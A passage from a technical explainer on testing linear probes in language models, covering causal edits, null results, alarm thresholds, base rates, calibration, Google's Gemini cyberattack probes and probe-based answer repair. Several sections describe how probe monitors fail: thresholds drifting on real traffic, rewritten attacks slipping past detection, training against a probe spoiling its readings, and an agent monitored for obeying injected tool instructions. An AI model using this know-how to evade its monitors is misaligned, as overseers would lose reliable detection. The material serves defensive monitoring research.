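Redundancy can produce the same result. Suppose a model stores a concept as +1 or −1 in three coordinates and answers according to the sign of their sum. A probe that reads only the first coordinate is always right. When the concept is +1, reflecting that coordinate changes the sum from 3 to 1, so the answer stays the same even though the model uses the concept on every input. Reflecting along the direction of a probe that weights all three coordinates equally changes the sum from 3 to −3, which reverses the answer. Repeated projection, as in amnesic probing, can remove the remaining copies, but the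 damage from removing many directions eventually obscures the effect of interest.

The model may also rebuild what the edit removed, which researchers call self-repair. The digits are still in the prompt, and later layers can attend to them and recompute the carry. A tester can check for this by fitting probes at later layers on unedited runs and applying them to edited runs. If the concept's old value returns a few layers after the edit, the null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

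Editing can create hidden states that the model never produces on its own, which is a problem for both kinds of result. Such a state may have no effect on later layers, or it may lead to nonsense. In the quirky models, reflection at early layers left the output no better than random whichever probe Mallen and colleagues used, probably because it pushed the hidden states out of their normal range. Activation patching avoids inventing a state by copying one from another run, although the copied state may still not fit its new context. Patching failed for carries too, so unnatural states can't be the whole explanation there.

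An effect can also be real but too small to change the answer. Counting changed answers misses every case where the model went from 95% to 60% confidence in "True". Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use a graded measure for patching instead. They run the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, then put the clean hidden state into the corrupted run. LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, and

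NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted)/(LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 after patching, NLD is 3/8. The patch restores over a third of the difference, but the model still gives the corrupted answer.

A null result at one intervention strength doesn't settle whether the model uses the concept. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of the features that ranked high in both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. Removing the last of these features pushed the answer the other way and partly cancelled the effect. They would have missed most of the effect if they had tested only the largest edit.

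A null result is most informative when validation probes confirm that the edit changed the concept, the change persists in later layers, and the same procedure changes behaviour when applied to another concept the model is known to use.

### Several tasks and several layers

A single task can't separate a concept from the words of the answer. If an edit along a truth direction turns "Yes" into "No", it may have changed what the model takes to be true, or it may just favour "No". Asking the question both ways separates the two:

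| Question about a true statement | Before the edit | If the edit changes truth | If the edit favours "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | Yes | No | No |
| Is this statement false? | No | Yes | No |

The tester should also include tasks that don't depend on the concept, such as naming the statement's language. An edit that disrupts these tasks as much as it disrupts the truth questions has damaged the model generally.

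Results can vary even within one task. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 24% of the answers about Spanish–English translations but none of the answers about animal classes. They suggest that the model's answers in the unaffected categories were too far from changing for a small edit to change them.

Whether a concept appears unused can also depend on how the model does the task. In the amnesic probing results above, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT could do the task with little use of grammar. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The first drop is small, but the same kind of removal had slightly improved accuracy when the word was visible.

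The tokens that an intervention has to edit can depend on the layer. Li and colleagues trained models to track a few objects through a series of rearrangements, then patched hidden states layer by layer. In one of the two mechanisms the models learned, each layer combines stretches of the sequence twice as long as those in the previous layer, so the number of tokens that must be patched grows exponentially with depth. An edit at one token and one layer can easily miss information that is still spread over other tokens.

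Each layer needs its own random controls, because an edit of a given length disrupts the model more at some layers than at others. Sahoo and colleagues found larger effects when they steered early layers, but random directions had comparable effects there. Scaling the edit to the typical length of a layer's hidden states makes layers easier to compare.

Testing many layers can also produce false positives. With 40 layers and a 5% threshold, about two will appear to work even if the direction has no effect. The tester can avoid this by choosing the layer, strength and token positions on one set of prompts and reporting the effect on another.

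The final step in testing robustness is to repeat the edit on misspelt, reworded or unfamiliar inputs, keeping the direction and strength the same. If the edit stops working on these inputs but the frozen probe still detects the concept, the model may have switched to using other information for its answer, which the probe's accuracy would not reveal.

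## Basing decisions on the probe's output

An outside system can act on a probe's output whether or not the model uses the concept being probed. The system might flag a message, or it might withhold or try to repair an answer that the probe rates as probably wrong. Each decision needs a threshold, and its consequences depend on the base rate, which is how common the concept is in the traffic the system handles.

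### Rare positives and false alarms

Suppose a system receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are malicious:

precision = π·TPR/(π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Here π is the base rate, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. The table uses the detection rates that *Latent Undertow* measured at two false-positive rates, on clean text and on text with a few typos.

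| | 1% threshold, clean | 1% threshold, typos | 5% threshold, clean | 5% threshold, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages caught | 97.4 | 85.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| Malicious messages missed | 2.6 | 14.6 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 8.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

With typos, the probe misses 12 more malicious messages at the 1% threshold, but its precision is under 10% either way. Total alarms fall only from about 1,096 to 1,084, so operators who watch the alarm volume would probably not notice the additional misses.

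Blocking every flagged message would stop more than ten harmless messages for each malicious one. Such a probe is more useful as a first filter that passes about 1,100 messages, instead of all 100,000, to a more resource-intensive check. If the second check catches 95% of malicious messages, flags 1% of harmless ones, and errs independently of the probe, then on clean text about 10 false alarms would remain and precision would rise to 90%.

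The second check can remove the probe's false alarms, but it is not run on the messages that the probe missed. A probe used as a first filter should therefore have a looser threshold than one that blocks messages by itself. Moving from 1% to 5% adds about 4,000 checks and reduces the number of malicious messages missed because of typos from 12 to about 3.

### Thresholds that fail on new traffic

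A threshold set for 1% false alarms keeps that rate only if the harmless messages used to set it resemble the ones the system will receive.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this for several detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. One was a logistic probe. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users. They also set new thresholds on ToxicChat. The detection rates and AUROCs in the table are averages over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

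| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Caught, Dolly threshold | Caught, 5% ToxicChat threshold | Caught, 1% ToxicChat threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.950 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.938 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% | 0.881 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0.889 |

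The threshold set on Dolly prompts was too low for real traffic, so it caused the extra false alarms and made detection look better than it was. The probe was trained with other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which probably contributed to its unusually low scores on Dolly prompts. A developer who calibrates a threshold on held-out data from the training source is likely to set it too low as well.

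Averages over attack types also hid complete failures. On Vicuna, the probe had an AUROC of 0.885 for one type of attack but caught none of those attacks at the 5% threshold. This can happen if every attack scores higher than 88.5% of the harmless prompts but none scores higher than 95% of them.

A new threshold can restore a probe's performance only if the probe still ranks examples well. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a readout direction moved between 20 domains kept nearly the same average AUROC (0.952 within a domain, 0.943 across domains). A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Resetting the threshold for each domain is a reasonable fix in that case. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), by contrast, readouts with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad contrast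 fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched pairs, and substantial error remained even when thresholds were chosen on such pairs.

The calibration set also has to be large enough to certify the false-positive rate. Suppose the tester sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. If future harmless examples come from the same distribution, the chance that more than a share α of them will exceed the threshold is (1 − α)^m. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this to show that certifying a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 examples. By the same formula, a rate of 1% takes 299.

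Even a certified threshold can fail if the data change. Gao monitored an AI agent to predict whether it would carry out instructions injected into a tool's output it had read. Thresholds certified on 100 harmless cases to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% in the test. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

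The false positive rate also has to be measured on the right unit. If a single flagged reading flags the whole task, a probe that wrongly flags 5% of individual readings will wrongly flag about 40% of tasks with ten independent readings (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). In the agent test, each case consisted of ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of whole cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

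Choosing a probe by its AUROC can therefore lead to the wrong choice. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well specifically at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms.

### Scores as probabilities

Some decisions need a probability as well as a ranking. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 4 and withholding an answer has a loss of 1. The system should then answer only if the chance of being correct is above 75%, because at 75% the expected loss from answering is 4·(1 − 0.75) = 1, the same as from withholding. If a probe gives a score of 0.9 to answers of which only 60% are correct, a system that treats the score as a probability will give those answers, with an expected loss of 1.6 each instead of 1.

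A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the answers that it scores near 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n)·|share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

The tester sorts the n examples into bins by score, with n_b examples in bin b. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found an average error of 0.341 over 16 combinations of model and writing style. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores of separate labelled examples, reduced the average error to 0.135.

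In the medical study, an error below 0.05 counts as good calibration, and all but one of the 16 combinations stayed above that after scaling. But each final test split only about 100 examples into ten bins. With that few examples, a perfectly calibrated probe whose scores were evenly spread would have an error of about 0.10 from chance alone, so the scaled probes may be better calibrated than the measured errors indicate. The raw scores were clearly unusable as probabilities. For one model, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

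A change in the base rate also spoils calibration. A probe trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless messages might give a message a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 that it is malicious. If only one message in 1,000 is malicious, dividing those odds by 999 gives a probability of about 9%. This correction assumes that malicious and harmless messages each look the same as they did in training. If they don't, the scores have to be recalibrated on new labelled data.

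### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

The main training set had about 3,200 prompts. None were long, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation becomes malicious over several messages. The tests included long prompts filled with code (the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens), multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

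Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on the harmless security questions a weight of 2. The table compares some of the probe designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same messages.

| Classifier | How it combines tokens | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks |
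|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention | Learned weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | Highest token for each of 20 scorers | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reads the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

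The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed nearly every long attack because the request's few tokens barely change the average. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −0.999. Using the highest token score avoids this problem, but one odd token in a long harmless file can set off a false alarm. Rolling attention is a compromise, since ten neighbouring tokens have to score highly together.

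Kramár and colleagues also report that their training procedure suited larger probes. On other datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. That may have weakened both linear probes in the table, but it can't explain the failure on long attacks. The probe with the moving average uses linear weights trained in the same way and missed only 1.7% of those attacks, so the hidden states contained a signal that linear weights could detect, and the other probe's averaging lost it. However, the moving-average probe also wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

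The averaging probe had a weighted test error of 6.2%, compared with 8.6% for the moving-average probe. It ranked better because the measure weights false alarms heavily, but it missed 99% of long attacks, which the weighted figures alone don't show.

Rolling attention had a test error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rolling attention cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had an error of 2.4% but was 22 times as expensive to train.

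The researchers then combined the rolling attention probe with Flash, using two thresholds. The system accepts messages that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. This gave a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The evidence is weaker for the gain in accuracy than for the saving, because the error bars overlap and the reported curves come from trying many thresholds on the test data. It is also unclear what share of messages went to Flash at the setting with the lowest error, since the paper gives about 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix.

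Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), pairing a probe with a small external classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while pairing two external classifiers helped only a little. The probe's errors overlapped less with the external classifier's, even though both were trained on the same data.

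The Gemini work did not solve the problem of attacks rewritten to escape detection. Rolling attention missed 42% of these attacks, and Flash missed 21%. More generally, training a model or optimising inputs against a probe can make the probe's readings unreliable, even if they were accurate before.

### Detecting and repairing wrong answers

A probe can also help correct an answer if the model holds the right information but fails to use it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this with lists that pair eight nouns with eight actions. After 64 random tokens, the model had to name the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were new in every trial, so the model couldn't answer from memory.

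On trials that the models got wrong, a linear probe on the last token's hidden state identified the correct action 32.1% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from picking one of the listed actions at random.

To detect the model's errors, the researchers scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe disagreed with the model. Over 16 models, this score had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's, since a probe can be confident in the right answer when the model is wrong.

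They then froze the probes for six models and changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler. The average advantage over the model's confidence was 0.100, compared with 0.120 for the same models before the changes, and it was positive for every model under each of the three shifts. When they combined two shifts, the advantage became negative for one model. These figures measure the gap between two detectors, so they don't show how much each one deteriorated. The model's confidence was also a fairly weak baseline. In the original setting, the entropy of the model's output, or how widely it spreads probability over the possible answers, detected errors almost as well as the signed score.

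For the repair, the system acts only when the probe and the model disagree. It adds

½·‖h‖·(μ_probe − μ_model)/‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

to the hidden state h, where μ_probe and μ_model are the average training states for the action that the probe read and for the one that the model gave. No correct label is necessary. In a version with six pairs and more filler, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. It corrected 10% to 67% of wrong answers, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2% to 18%.

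The repair also spoiled some correct answers, so the base rate matters here as well. If a model's accuracy is A, the repair corrects a share r of its wrong answers and preserves a share k of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·r − A·(1 − k)

Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 32% of the time before the repair, with r = 0.31 and k = 0.64, which gives a gain of about 10 points. With the same r and k, the repair would have lowered accuracy if the model had started above 46%. The two models that started near 89% gained 2 points or less.

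The method has so far worked on an artificial task with one-word answers. In a separate replication with a fixed layer and strength, it corrected at most 19% of errors in four small models. Even shifts towards the known correct answer corrected only 13% to 38% of errors in that replication, so a better probe alone would still have left most errors uncorrected.

### What a robustness report should contain

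For the latent space:

- The layer, the token positions and how the probe combines them, with the size of each perturbation relative to typical hidden states.
- The held-out performance of a probe refitted after each change, next to that of a text-only baseline.

For the probe:

- How well refits on separate halves of the training data agree.
- The frozen probe's AUROC and its true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, separately for each kind of change and each type of positive example.
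- Results on examples where the concept changes but the wording hardly does, and where likely confounds point the other way.
- The source and size of the calibration set, and the false-positive rate that the threshold actually gives on realistic traffic.

For the downstream task:

- If the claim is that the model uses the concept, the effect of editing along the probe direction, compared with random edits of the same size.
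- If a system acts on the probe, the expected base rate, the unit that each alarm refers to, and the resulting numbers of misses and false alarms.
- The performance and cost of the whole system, including any second check and any correct answers that a repair spoils, compared with simpler signals such as the model's own confidence.
- Whether anyone has trained or optimised against the probe.
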